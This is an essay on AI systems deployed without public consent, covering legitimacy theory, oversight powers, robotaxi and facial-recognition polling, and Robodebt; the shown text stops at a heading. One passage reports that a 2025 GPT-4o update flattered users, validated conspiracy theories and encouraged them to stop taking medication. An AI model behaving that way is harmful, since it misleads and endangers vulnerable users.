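# What happens to oversight when AI deployment outpaces public consent

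## Consent, legitimacy and oversight: the terms of the question

Companies and public agencies often put artificial intelligence (AI) into wide use without first asking the people it affects. A firm sends driverless taxis into a city, a police force points face-matching cameras at a shopping street, or a welfare agency uses software to work out who owes it money. Many people object, many more never get the chance, and a regulator, council or court is formally responsible for overseeing the system. The question is what then happens to that overseer. It may use its powers, lose them (for example, because a higher level of government takes them away), or end up approving a system that has already been running for years. Whether the missing consent causes any of this is a separate question that is harder to establish.

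Three cases supply most of the evidence.

Robotaxis are driverless cars for hire. In August 2023, a California regulator let two companies, Cruise and Waymo, sell robotaxi rides across San Francisco at all hours, over the city's objections. That October, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, another state agency suspended the company's driverless permits.

San Francisco barred its police from using facial recognition in 2019. Other American cities passed similar bans, and some later loosened or repealed them. In Britain, police spent years scanning crowds with live facial recognition (cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist) without any statute written for the purpose.

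Welfare agencies were early users of automated decision systems, meaning software that uses anything from fixed rules to machine learning to make or steer official decisions about people. Australia's Robodebt scheme claimed debts from hundreds of thousands of people by averaging their yearly income, until the government conceded in a 2019 court case that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

### What counts as consent

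Public consent is agreement to a deployment by the people it affects, given directly or through elected bodies. Neither using a system nor staying silent about it amounts to consent.

Whose consent is at issue depends on who counts as affected. *The urban right to AI* (2026) includes residents, workers and visitors as well as the identifiable users of AI in public space. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, take a view about as broad: a chatbot may affect its users' loved ones, and software that takes notes at a doctor's appointment affects the patient as well as the doctor. By this reasoning, a robotaxi affects the cyclist in the next lane as well as its passengers.

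In *The Legitimation of Power*, the political theorist Beetham (1991) argues that consent requires an action that a society recognises as agreement, such as a vote, an oath or a contract. Silence is therefore not evidence of consent, although some philosophers, including John Locke, held that people can consent tacitly. Motive does not matter, so a person who agrees purely out of self-interest has still agreed. By that test, a passenger who accepts a robotaxi company's terms has consented to something, but only for themselves. Householders in earlier centuries could consent for their wives, children and tenants. Beetham notes that modern individualist societies accept consent on behalf of others only from someone who acts explicitly as a representative, which is why elected bodies matter so much when a system affects a whole city.

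Trust is an expectation that a system or its operator will behave well, and either trust or consent can exist without the other. Residents might vote for a trial of a technology most of them distrust, provided they can end it, or they might trust a system nobody asked them about. Tolerance is weaker than both, since people put up with many things because they have not noticed them or cannot avoid them. Polls mostly measure trust, so a finding of widespread distrust does not by itself show that the public has refused anything.

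A consultation also does not establish that the public has agreed. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared how the United States, Colombia and Australia consulted their citizens on AI, and examined, among other things, whether each government gave evidence that it had used the replies. It concluded that policymakers are not really listening.

Consent cannot require that everyone gets what they wanted. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision as fair. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) tested one way to encourage it. All 181 participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences, and those who explored a display of other people's experiences with the issue rated the process as more legitimate. The experiment was small and far removed from a neighbourhood that has lost a fight over cameras,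 but it suggests that people can oppose an outcome without rejecting the decision.

### Where legitimacy comes from

Legitimacy is the acceptance of a power as rightful because of how it was authorised, how it is exercised or what it delivers. Beetham breaks it into three conditions. The power must conform to established rules, the powerful and their subordinates must share beliefs that justify those rules, and the subordinates must have shown their consent through actions. Each condition is a matter of degree and can fail on its own. A police force that uses cameras to identify people might meet the first if a general statute lets officers film in public, only partly meet the second where people believe that officers need a reason to check anyone's identity, and fail the third entirely because no elected body voted on the cameras.

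Beetham uses the phrase "legitimacy deficit" only for failures of the second of his three conditions. For AI, the term should cover any gap between the reach of a deployment and the consent or authorisation behind it, because any of the three conditions may fail.

Beetham was arguing against the sociologist Max Weber, for whom power was legitimate if the people involved believed it to be. Beetham remarks that this view ultimately implies that communist rule in Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989 through poor public relations. His own test is whether people's beliefs justify the power, which an observer can judge from laws, votes and conduct without a questionnaire. Oddly, Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, cites Beetham in support of something close to Weber's definition, namely a widespread belief among those subject to power that its holders exercise it rightfully. A hostile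 poll is direct evidence of a legitimacy problem on Abiri's definition but only a clue on Beetham's, under which a deployment that breaks the law is less than fully legitimate even if it polls well.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, divides the subject another way, starting from Abraham Lincoln's phrases "government by the people" and "government for the people". Decisions have input legitimacy when they originate in the preferences of the people they bind. They have output legitimacy when they serve those people's common interest, which for Scharpf includes protecting individuals and minorities from the majority. The two can conflict. Seeking everyone's agreement may prevent any effective solution, while a central government's uniform policy may solve a problem more effectively but fit local preferences less well. Schmidt (2010),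 in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a third source, "throughput", meaning the accountability and openness of the process between input and output.

The usual arguments for deploying AI before the public has consented appeal to outputs, such as fewer crashes, more arrests and less fraud. Deployers are counting on these results to make up for the missing consent. Abiri doubts that they will, arguing that a system's usefulness does not authorise it, and predicts resistance, regulatory backlash and paralysis where authorisation is missing. Abiri's main example is social media, where companies made it much easier for people to reach an audience and still met a crisis of trust. However, Abiri reports only "real prospects" of users leaving and of tighter regulation, not that either has happened. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) takes a firmer position on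 AI in public space, arguing that it needs democratic authorisation, which transparency alone cannot provide.

Scharpf (2007), in *Reflections on multilevel legitimacy*, says the function of legitimacy is to secure voluntary compliance with unwelcome exercises of authority. Beetham argues that power can survive without legitimacy, but that it takes more resources to maintain, because its holders have to rely on incentives and force. It also becomes less effective, just as a teacher who spends the lesson keeping order gets less teaching done. This reasoning fits some AI deployments better than others. A welfare agency needs claimants to send in their documents and answer its letters. A robotaxi company needs very little from the people its cars drive past, so their disapproval may not affect it until it reaches an official with the power to act.

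Businesses discuss the problem in terms of a "social licence to operate", which Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression 'social licence to operate'*, describes as the extent to which local communities and other stakeholders approve of a project or organisation. Many papers credit the phrase to Jim Cooney in March 1997, but Vanclay found earlier uses, including one by the head of an Australian bank in August 1996, and traces the idea to discussions of corporate responsibility earlier in the 1990s. In the late 1990s, managers at a Canadian forestry company could not find a definition, so they made one up, "meeting social expectations beyond the law". Vanclay still finds the concept useful for understanding how communities experience a project, though the full title of *The Social Licence to Operate* includes "industry shield" and "empty buzzword" among the things it might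 be. The concept is less useful for questions of public consent because nobody issues the licence, so nobody can be shown to have withdrawn it.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, applied the idea to AI in January 2026, when he warned that the industry would "quickly lose even the social permission" to use scarce energy if its products did not improve people's lives (PC Gamer, *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI*, 2026). He treats this permission as depending entirely on the products' benefits, and he assumes that the public has already granted it.

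### Four powers of oversight

Oversight is the power of a body other than the deployer to permit, inspect, correct or stop a system. A company that corrects its own system in response to public complaints is therefore not under oversight in this sense. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. The company reversed the change about a week later, and Dai and colleagues attribute the reversal to the users' posts.

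The US Food and Drug Administration has all four powers over medical devices, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes. It reviews devices before they go on sale (permit) and keeps a database of adverse events (inspect). It can also order recalls and label changes (correct) and withdraw marketing authorisation (stop). By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI.

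In other cases, an overseer has some of these powers but not others. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and some American judges consult it at sentencing. According to Rost, Wisconsin's Supreme Court required written warnings about the program's limitations and forbade judges to treat its score as decisive. The court corrected how the program was used but could not inspect it, because the developer's method was a trade secret. In New Orleans, a ban on facial recognition software did not stop police from using it, according to an incident database that Dai and colleagues cite. The power to stop a system is of little use to an overseer that cannot see what the deployer is doing, so losing the ability to inspect can matter more than a change in the law, though it attracts far less notice.

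### Collingridge's dilemma

Timing affects all four powers. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem he called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

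*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or leaded petrol. By the time the damage was obvious, decades later, other technologies depended on the car, so changing it meant changing them too. Legal scholars describe a related "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies both ideas to generative AI, many of whose risks became apparent only after wide deployment.

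Collingridge did not think his dilemma insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out, though people often cite it as a reason for despair. He recommended favoring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo at little expense. Genus and Stirling add that later writers neglect his other proposals, such as keeping several technical options open and making experts less dogmatic.

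Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend without some ability to predict its effects. In 1908 no one could have priced a system for monitoring exhaust fumes. This is a good objection to treating the remedy as a universal rule. Croy's more useful point may be that most technologies are not as new as the car was in 1908. The effects of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast. Robodebt's error was also predictable, since simple arithmetic would have shown that averaging a year's income misstates the fortnightly earnings of a person with irregular work.

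The dilemma concerns knowledge rather than consent. A town council in 1908 could not have foreseen leaded petrol, but it could have asked residents whether they wanted cars in their street. Ignorance of the consequences therefore does not explain why nobody asked. The residents' answer would have covered only the effects they could imagine, so early consent may need renewing as other effects appear.

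### What can happen to oversight, and how to tell

Several outcomes recur when a system is deployed before the people it affects have consented. A suspension temporarily or conditionally withdraws one operator's permission, whereas a ban forbids a kind of use to everyone it covers. Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence on policymakers produces a policy outcome against the public interest. Weakened oversight is an overseer's loss of power, information, staff or enforcement, whatever the cause. Later authorisation is a law or ruling that approves a deployment already under way. A repair of consent occurs when the affected people come to agree to a system that was deployed without their agreement.

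| Outcome | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension or ban | A dated order or rule, after which the use stops | The operator left for commercial reasons, or the use carried on |
| Capture | Industry influence that produced a decision against the public interest | Officials would have decided the same way without it |
| Weakened oversight | Fewer inspections, penalties, staff or data, even under unchanged rules | The overseer had fewer systems or incidents to deal with |
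| Later authorisation | A deployment older than the law or ruling that approves it | The new law ends most of the existing use |
| Repair of consent | A vote or similar act by people who could have refused | Complaints faded, but nobody had a chance to refuse |

These outcomes overlap. Capture is a claim about causes, but an observer can document a shrinking inspectorate or a late statute without knowing who wanted it. A legislature may cut a regulator's staff because companies lobbied for the cut, or because it was cutting staff at every agency. Preemption, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules, is also hard to classify, because a state that takes away a city's power to permit or stop deployment may then supervise more strictly or hardly at all.

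Repair is the easiest outcome to claim falsely. Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguished legitimacy based on an audience's self-interest, on its moral approval, and on its taking an organisation for granted. People who have grown used to cameras on their high street may give an organisation the third kind without having agreed to anything. Beetham does not count publicity campaigns by the powerful as legitimation, which he thinks can come only from the public actions of the people under them. Abiri's proposals for repair are more demanding: rules made in institutions the public already treats as authoritative, reasons given in terms it finds familiar, and impartial review with real remedies. A deployer that accepted these proposals would also have to accept that the public might refuse.

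Documenting an outcome does not establish its cause. When a regulator suspends an operator after a crash, the crash alone may explain the suspension, and the regulator might have treated a popular company the same way. Lack of consent becomes a plausible cause if similar accidents bring harsher treatment where opposition is stronger, or if officials act on objections before anyone has been hurt. The dilemma of control offers another explanation for delay, which is that the overseer did not yet know enough. That explanation fails where the overseer had the evidence and still did nothing.

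## How deployment gets ahead of consent, and how wide the gap is

AI systems often reach the public without a public decision because the law does not require one. A company may generally do whatever no rule forbids, so it can put a new kind of machine on the street before any legislature has considered it. Minnesota, for instance, has no state law on self-driving cars. Alphabet's Waymo began testing there in November 2025 with fewer than ten cars, each with a driver in the front seat (Rogelberg, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*, 2026).

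Public agencies need legal authority for what they do, but they can often rely on a broad power they already hold. Australian officials treated Robodebt as an exercise of their existing power to recover overpaid benefits, so Parliament never voted on income averaging. In Britain, the Home Office (the interior ministry) announced ten live facial recognition vans for seven police forces in 2025, then another 40 in January 2026. These were spending decisions, and no statute governed how police could use the vans. According to Statewatch's *England*, Cambridgeshire police brought the technology to Peterborough, in eastern England, without buying anything, by borrowing vans from the neighbouring Bedfordshire force.

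Officials may also approve a system as a pilot and then keep it. London's Metropolitan Police began trials of live facial recognition in 2016 and moved to operational use in January 2020. The force later ran another pilot, with cameras on lampposts in Croydon, south London, and scanned almost half a million faces in six months. It announced that the system had produced only one false alert, but did not release the full evaluation at the same time. By then the government had already announced the 40 extra vans, so the pilot could not inform that decision.

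A company that can choose where to launch can pick the place with the fewest requirements. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company had not obtained a permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, whose governor publicly welcomed them. Arizonans had arguably given some indirect consent by electing him, but a state that competes for companies has a reason to keep its requirements light.

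### Launching first and changing the law later

Uber is also a leading example in Pollman and Barry's *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017). The law professors use the title phrase for companies whose business plans depend heavily on changing the law. Besides lobbying, such companies operate in legal grey areas, where it is unclear whether existing rules apply. Some try to enter a market quickly and grow "too big to ban" before regulators can respond, and if regulators do act, the companies mobilise their users. According to Pollman and Barry's summary of the article, Uber rallied riders and drivers around the world and used their support to pressure politicians into changing the law. Tesla fought state laws that stood in the way of selling cars directly to customers.

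Launching quickly helps a company because a regulator finds it harder to refuse a permit once people use the service. A refusal before launch disappoints one company, but a refusal two years later would also take the service away from everyone who has come to rely on it, and they could blame the official responsible.

Waymo fits Pollman and Barry's definition better than it fits their list of tactics. According to Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026), it spent more than $1 million on federal lobbying between April and June 2026, over twice as much as a year earlier, to seek a faster route to fully driverless commercial services. It was already carrying passengers in several states. However, it had obtained the permits that California requires, and it cannot yet call on a mass of loyal customers as Uber did, because most Americans have never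 ridden in its cars.

There is a reasonable case for launching first, because people find it hard to judge a service they have never seen, and established businesses can use prior-approval requirements to keep rivals out. Uber's popularity with its riders was evidence that the old taxi rules had served them badly. But customers can consent only for themselves, so measuring the gap between deployment and public consent requires asking non-customers too.

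### Robotaxis

Waymo's fleet grew from about 700 cars in early 2025 to about 4,000 by September 2026, according to Rogelberg. That month the company extended its public service to Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 American cities (dpa-AFX, *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa*, 2026). In California alone, it completed a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in September. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, adds that Waymo drives nearly half its miles there without a passenger, which means the Waymo cars other road users encounter are often empty.

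Fares do not cover the cost of this growth. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The division also contains other ventures, but the figures suggest that investors' hopes determine how fast Waymo expands at least as much as demand from riders does.

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. Of those surveyed, 71% said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, including 43% who chose "not at all", while only 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*).

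Someone who would never get into a robotaxi may not object to other people doing so, so asking whether the cars should be allowed comes closer to measuring consent. In May 2026, the polling company YouGov asked 1,112 adult US citizens whether they would support or oppose "allowing driverless taxis to operate in your city or town" (*Driverless Cars*, 2026). Opponents outnumbered supporters by 51% to 31%, with 18% unsure. That bare majority is well short of Pew's 71%, so a sizeable group is probably nervous about the cars without wanting to keep them out. Respondents agreed more about regulation of driverless cars, with 71% wanting more and only 6% wanting less.

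A larger survey, of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026, also asked about being outside the car. It was conducted by the TBD National Center, a transport research centre led by the University of Texas at Austin. Batur and Pendyala report in *America meets the self-driving car* that 24.7% would feel comfortable riding alone in an autonomous vehicle and 22.0% walking or cycling near one. People were no more comfortable with an encounter they might be unable to avoid than with a ride they could turn down. About 7% had ridden in such a vehicle, slightly more than Pew's 5%, possibly because "autonomous vehicle" is a looser term than "driverless car". Three in four agreed that communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport.

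National polls mostly reach people who have no robotaxis nearby. In YouGov's May survey, only 19% believed that driverless taxis were available in their city or town, and Waymo's 4,000 vehicles are a tiny share of the 298 million registered in the United States. The views of people in cities where robotaxis operate matter more for consent. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026. According to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), 5% had used a driverless ride service in the previous year, and only 9% considered the vehicles safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any mode of transport in the survey. The researchers could not tell whether people distrusted Waymo's technology or how other drivers would react to it. Many county residents also live outside Waymo's service area.

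Public opinion looks more favorable in Texas, another state with robotaxis. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reported in June that Texans supported the idea of self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. This result does not contradict YouGov's, because it is easier to support the idea than to support robotaxis in one's own town.

Britons are more hostile to driverless cars. In January 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 adults whether fully driverless cars, "vehicles with no human driver on board", should be allowed on British roads, and 62% said no while 20% said yes. Londoners were less negative. In a June YouGov survey of 1,053 Londoners for the London Assembly and the Greater London Authority, 42% opposed the use of autonomous passenger vehicles in London and 29% supported it. Some of that difference may come from how the questions were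 worded, since a person can dislike a service without wanting the law to forbid it.

### Police facial recognition

Live facial recognition scans far more people than robotaxis carry, and none of them choose it, because the cameras must scan everyone who passes to find the few on the watchlist. Essex police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025, and London's police scanned 1.7 million in the first four months of 2026, according to Statewatch. These are counts of scans, so a commuter who passes a camera every morning is counted many times.

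Yet the public views police facial recognition far more favourably than robotaxis. The psychologists Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray surveyed 1,107 people across the United Kingdom in 2020 and 1,001 people in England and Wales in January 2026, and described the results in an article that the University of Reading republished. Support for police use of the technology in criminal investigations was 90% in the first survey and 89% in the second. Support for using it to search for missing people rose from 86% to 89%. The share who felt comfortable with police using it to search for people on watchlists, which is closer to what street cameras do, was 79% in 2020 and almost 80% in 2026.

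These numbers do not establish consent to live scanning, because facial recognition in a criminal investigation can also mean comparing a burglar's image from a security camera with police photographs, which doesn't require scanning anyone else's face on the street. All police forces in the United Kingdom can run such searches after the event, whereas 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live cameras when Ritchie and Gray wrote. People who approve of catching criminals may still disagree about where the cameras should go. In May 2026, London's police used live facial recognition as part of a protest operation for the first time, and answers to a question about criminal investigations or missing people cannot show whether the public accepts that.

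Most respondents also knew little about the technology they were endorsing. In 2026, only around 10% felt confident that they knew a lot about how and when it is used. This weakens the result but doesn't make it worthless, because people can hold a firm view about a purpose without knowing the details.

The government opened a 12-week consultation on police use of facial recognition, but announced the increase from ten vans to 50 before the consultation closed. High public support suggests that ministers might well have persuaded the public to accept at least some of this expansion, but they went ahead without finding out. The gap here is therefore mainly a lack of authorisation, whereas robotaxis also face opposition from much of the public.

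### Automated welfare systems

No comparable figures exist for the welfare cases, because agencies mostly did not tell claimants that software was making or influencing decisions about them. People cannot consent to a system they have not heard of or usefully answer a poll about whether they trust it. Many of the people affected by Robodebt first encountered it through a letter about their income or a debt, and had to work out how the agency had arrived at the amount.

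Even a well-timed poll would have been hard to interpret. A survey of the general public mostly reaches people who do not claim benefits, and they may approve of a system intended to catch fraud. Claimants have more at stake, but they depend on the agency for their income and may hesitate to criticise it. Unlike a nervous passenger, who can choose another way to travel, they cannot get their benefits elsewhere, so their continued use of the benefits system is especially poor evidence of agreement.

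Welfare software was deployed with less public consent than in the other two cases, but the gap between deployment and consent looks smaller because survey data is missing. A ranking of technologies by their unpopularity in polls would put robotaxis first and leave out welfare software.

### Has trust been falling?

The robotaxi data are not a very good fit for the idea that AI spread while trust in it was collapsing. The longest series comes from AAA, the American motoring association, which asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Automotive Fleet reported that three in four were afraid in the first survey, in 2016. The figure was 78% in early 2017 (Gajanan, 2017, *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds*) and fell to 63% that December.

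Then, in March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018) describes how quickly opinion reversed. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reports that 73% of drivers were afraid of driverless vehicles by that spring, and *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* gives 71% for early 2019.

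Fear of self-driving cars had fallen to 55% by 2022, but it rose to 68% in 2023, according to Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*. AAA published that figure in March, seven months before the Cruise accident in San Francisco, so the accident cannot explain the rise. The share then fell to 66% in 2024 and 61% in January 2025, according to FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). Between 2024 and 2025, the share who trusted the cars rose from 9% to 13%.

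Fear was lower in 2025 than in 2017, but it rose and fell in between. Trust therefore appears to fall if a study starts in 2022 but to recover if it starts in 2018. The latest changes are also small. *Americans Are Still Afraid Of Robotaxis* (Kothari, 2025) reports a 2025 sample of 888 people, and with samples of that size a five-point change is only just larger than chance would usually produce. It also reports that enthusiasm for further development of self-driving cars fell from 18% to 13% that year, even as trust rose slightly.

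YouGov's surveys show a clearer recent recovery in support. *Driverless Cars* (2025) reports that 24% of the 1,164 citizens surveyed in September 2025 favoured driverless taxis in their own towns and 58% opposed them. By May 2026, support had risen by seven points and opposition had fallen by seven. Both changes are too large for the surveys' margins of error to explain. The share who expected widespread driverless cars to increase road deaths and injuries also fell, from 42% to 34%.

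The best evidence for declining trust is the AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026). It uses an annual survey with a random sample, which is generally a sounder basis for a trend than YouGov's panel of volunteers. Between 2019 and 2025, drivers became less comfortable with riding in robotaxis and fully self-driving private cars. But AAA's other series shows fear falling from 71% to 61% over roughly the same period. The two may conflict because the foundation counted only drivers with at least some familiarity with vehicle automation. As more people heard about the technology, that group may have come to include people who were warier than the enthusiasts who knew about it in 2019. The foundation's series also ends in the summer of 2025, before the recovery that YouGov found.

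In University of Reading surveys, the share of people who trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly fell from 63% in 2020 to around 55% in 2026, while support for its use in investigations barely changed. The two samples covered slightly different areas, but Scotland and Northern Ireland have only about a tenth of the UK's population, too little to account for an eight-point drop. More likely, people's view of the police changed more than their view of the technology. If so, independent supervision might win back trust where better accuracy would not.

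Trust also depends heavily on what a system is used for. J.D. Power, a consumer research company, found that 54% of people had high trust in self-driving vehicles for picking up food, but only 31% did for transporting children. The AAA Foundation found that drivers had grown more comfortable with fully automated trains but less comfortable with robotaxis. In Los Angeles, hardly anyone thought driverless cars were safe from crashes, but 21% of women considered them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for a ride with a human driver. A regulator would learn little about which uses to restrict from a single figure for "trust in AI", because it would hide these differences.

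### Whether experience builds trust

Companies that launch before the public has agreed often expect people to accept the product once they have tried it. People who have ridden in driverless cars are more positive about them. In the Pew survey, 40% of past riders chose one of the two most comfortable answers, compared with 5% of people who had never ridden. Batur and Pendyala also found that 72% of riders were comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else.

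However, people who already trust the cars are more likely to ride in them. Early riders were an unusual group in Batur and Pendyala's figures, where 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden, compared with 3.1% of those with some college education or an associate degree, and men were more than twice as likely as women to have ridden. Graduates, men and younger adults also expressed more comfort with the cars. AAA's 2016 survey has the same weakness. Drivers whose cars had semi-autonomous features were 75% more likely to trust self-driving technology, and AAA inferred that gradual experience eases fear, but people who distrust automation are less likely to buy those features.

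If riding caused the whole divide and everyone in the country took a ride, the share of Americans comfortable riding alone might rise from about 25% towards 72%, but it would stay at about 25% if the divide came entirely from who chooses to ride. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and a survey taken at a single time can't show where. Researchers could estimate the effect of riding much better by offering free rides to a random selection of people and surveying them before and afterwards, alongside a similar group who received no offer.

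Most of the recent recovery in support for local robotaxis must have come from people who had not ridden in a driverless car. Between YouGov's surveys in September 2025 and May 2026, support rose by seven points, but the share of people who had ridden in one rose only from 3% to 4%. Even if every new rider had become a supporter, they would account for only about one point of the rise. Some of the other new supporters may have grown used to seeing the cars, since the share of people who believed that driverless taxis operated in their own city or town rose from 12% to 19%. Others may have heard about them from friends or read about their safety record.

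Familiarity does not always improve a company's reputation, though. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of the company declined in 2026, while more of them would consider using it. People will use a convenient service even if they think less well of it. Batur and Pendyala's survey found that people who had ridden in an autonomous vehicle were just as likely as those who hadn't to want their community to have a say in the decisions.

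## When public distrust reaches regulators and when it does not

YouGov found that most Americans want more regulation of driverless cars, but regulators do not have to act on polls. Distrust changes rules only when people care enough to act, someone organises them, and an official has both the power to respond and something to gain by responding.

### From an opinion to a rule

Political scientists use "salience" to mean how much an issue weighs with people when they vote or act, as distinct from what they answer in a poll. Someone who tells a pollster that robotaxis should stay out of town may still choose a mayor based on rent policy. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) argues that voters can influence governments only when governments think voters are paying attention. An official therefore acts on a guess about salience, and a crowded public hearing may affect that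 guess more than a survey of a thousand people.

The economist Mancur Olson explained why many people who care still do nothing. If a city bans robotaxis, everyone who dislikes them benefits, including those who never wrote a letter, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Groups that already exist for other purposes, such as unions and civil liberties organisations, have staff and mailing lists and can take up the cause with little extra effort, but they have their own priorities. A drivers' union mainly wants to protect jobs, and it might accept a deal that does nothing for residents who worry about crashes.

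Even organised opponents may have persuaded an official who lacks final authority. Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, describe how Airbnb responded when European cities restricted short-term rentals. It lobbied the European Commission, whose rulings at the time let platform companies withhold data from local authorities. Voters in Barcelona could not change those rulings by replacing their mayor, because no mayor could overrule the Commission.

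Elected officials gain by responding to public distrust when doing so wins more votes than it loses. Appointed regulators don't face voters, but newspapers may blame them for a fatal crash, and few passengers will thank them for a convenient ride. This gives them good reason to act on a danger even if hardly anyone has noticed it, but little reason to act against a safe product just because most people dislike it.

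### How a 70% majority can lose

In a hypothetical city of 100,000 voters, 70,000 oppose robotaxis, but only 1% of those opponents would decide their vote on the issue. The 30,000 supporters include 2,000 people who travel to work by robotaxi every day or earn their living from the service, and 60% of those 2,000 would decide their vote on it.

| Group | Voters | Share who would vote on the issue | Votes that depend on it |
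|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 70,000 | 1% | 700 |
| Supporters who depend on robotaxis | 2,000 | 60% | 1,200 |
| Other supporters | 28,000 | 0% | 0 |

A councillor who backs a ban gains 700 votes and loses 1,200, even though 70% of the city supports the ban. Backing it gains votes overall only if more than 1,200 of its supporters, about 1.7% of them, would choose a candidate based on the issue. Suppose a serious accident raises the share who would do so to 3%. Backing the ban would then gain 2,100 votes, so the councillor should switch sides, although a poll would still show 70% for the ban and 30% against it.

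An intense minority can also form among the opponents. If 1,500 of them drive taxis and 60% of those drivers would vote on the issue, the drivers supply 900 votes and the other opponents supply 685. The total of 1,585 is more than the supporters' votes, even if no accident happens. All of this assumes that voters find out what the councillor did, which is unlikely if the decision concerns, say, the format of a company's safety reports.

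### Whether majorities get their way

The best-known test of majority influence on real decisions is Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in US federal policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They then compared three possible influences: the views of people on median incomes, those of people at the 90th percentile of income (a stand-in for economic elites), and the positions of powerful interest groups.

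Considered alone, the views of people on median incomes predicted policy fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When the model also included the views of affluent people and the positions of interest groups, that coefficient fell to 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the coefficients for affluent people and interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56. With the other influences held neutral, a policy change's chance of adoption rose from about 18% when one in five affluent people supported it to about 45% when four in five did. The chance stayed at around 30% regardless of how many average citizens supported the change. Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary Americans often get the policies they want, but only because richer people or organised groups happen to want them too.

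Other researchers used the same data to dispute this. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the middle-income and affluent groups took the same side on 89.6% of the policies. When two groups agree that often, it is hard to tell statistically which of them the government is following. On the 185 policies that divided them, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%, a gap that chance could easily explain. The affluent had a clearer advantage in getting changes adopted. The government made 37% of the changes that only they favoured and 26% of those that only the middle favoured. Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, likewise found that policy ends up about where it would if policymakers represented the middle class and ignored the affluent.

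The argument was still going on in May 2026, when the statistician Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires..."?*, questioned Enns about a new article. The article attributes Gilens's original finding to a decision to analyse only policies on which income groups differed. A reader's comment on the post shows how that can mislead. Suppose officials give rich and poor equal weight, and that 30% of the poor and 70% of the rich favour one policy, while the figures are reversed for another. Average support is 50% for both, so officials are equally likely to adopt either, and an analyst who looks at only these two would wrongly conclude that the poor have no influence. Gelman was not sure the political conclusion changes much, since people may always have understood the claim to mean that the rich have more influence than others. He and Enns agreed that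 the views of people at the 90th income percentile, a household income of about $146,000 in 2012, do not show what the truly rich want.

Gilens and Page found that when 80% of the public favoured a change, they got it only about 43% of the time, and narrow majorities got it about 30% of the time. This finding doesn't depend on separating the rich from everyone else, unlike their claim that average citizens have almost no influence, which now looks too strong. Since even popular changes usually fail, opponents of a new technology should do much better where the law requires a permit, because an official can keep the product out by doing nothing. If no rule exists, the company can launch, and its opponents need to change the law to stop it.

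The study covers federal policies that pollsters chose to ask about. Much AI oversight happens in less prominent places, such as state permit conditions and police purchasing, where the public may have even less influence.

### When few people are watching

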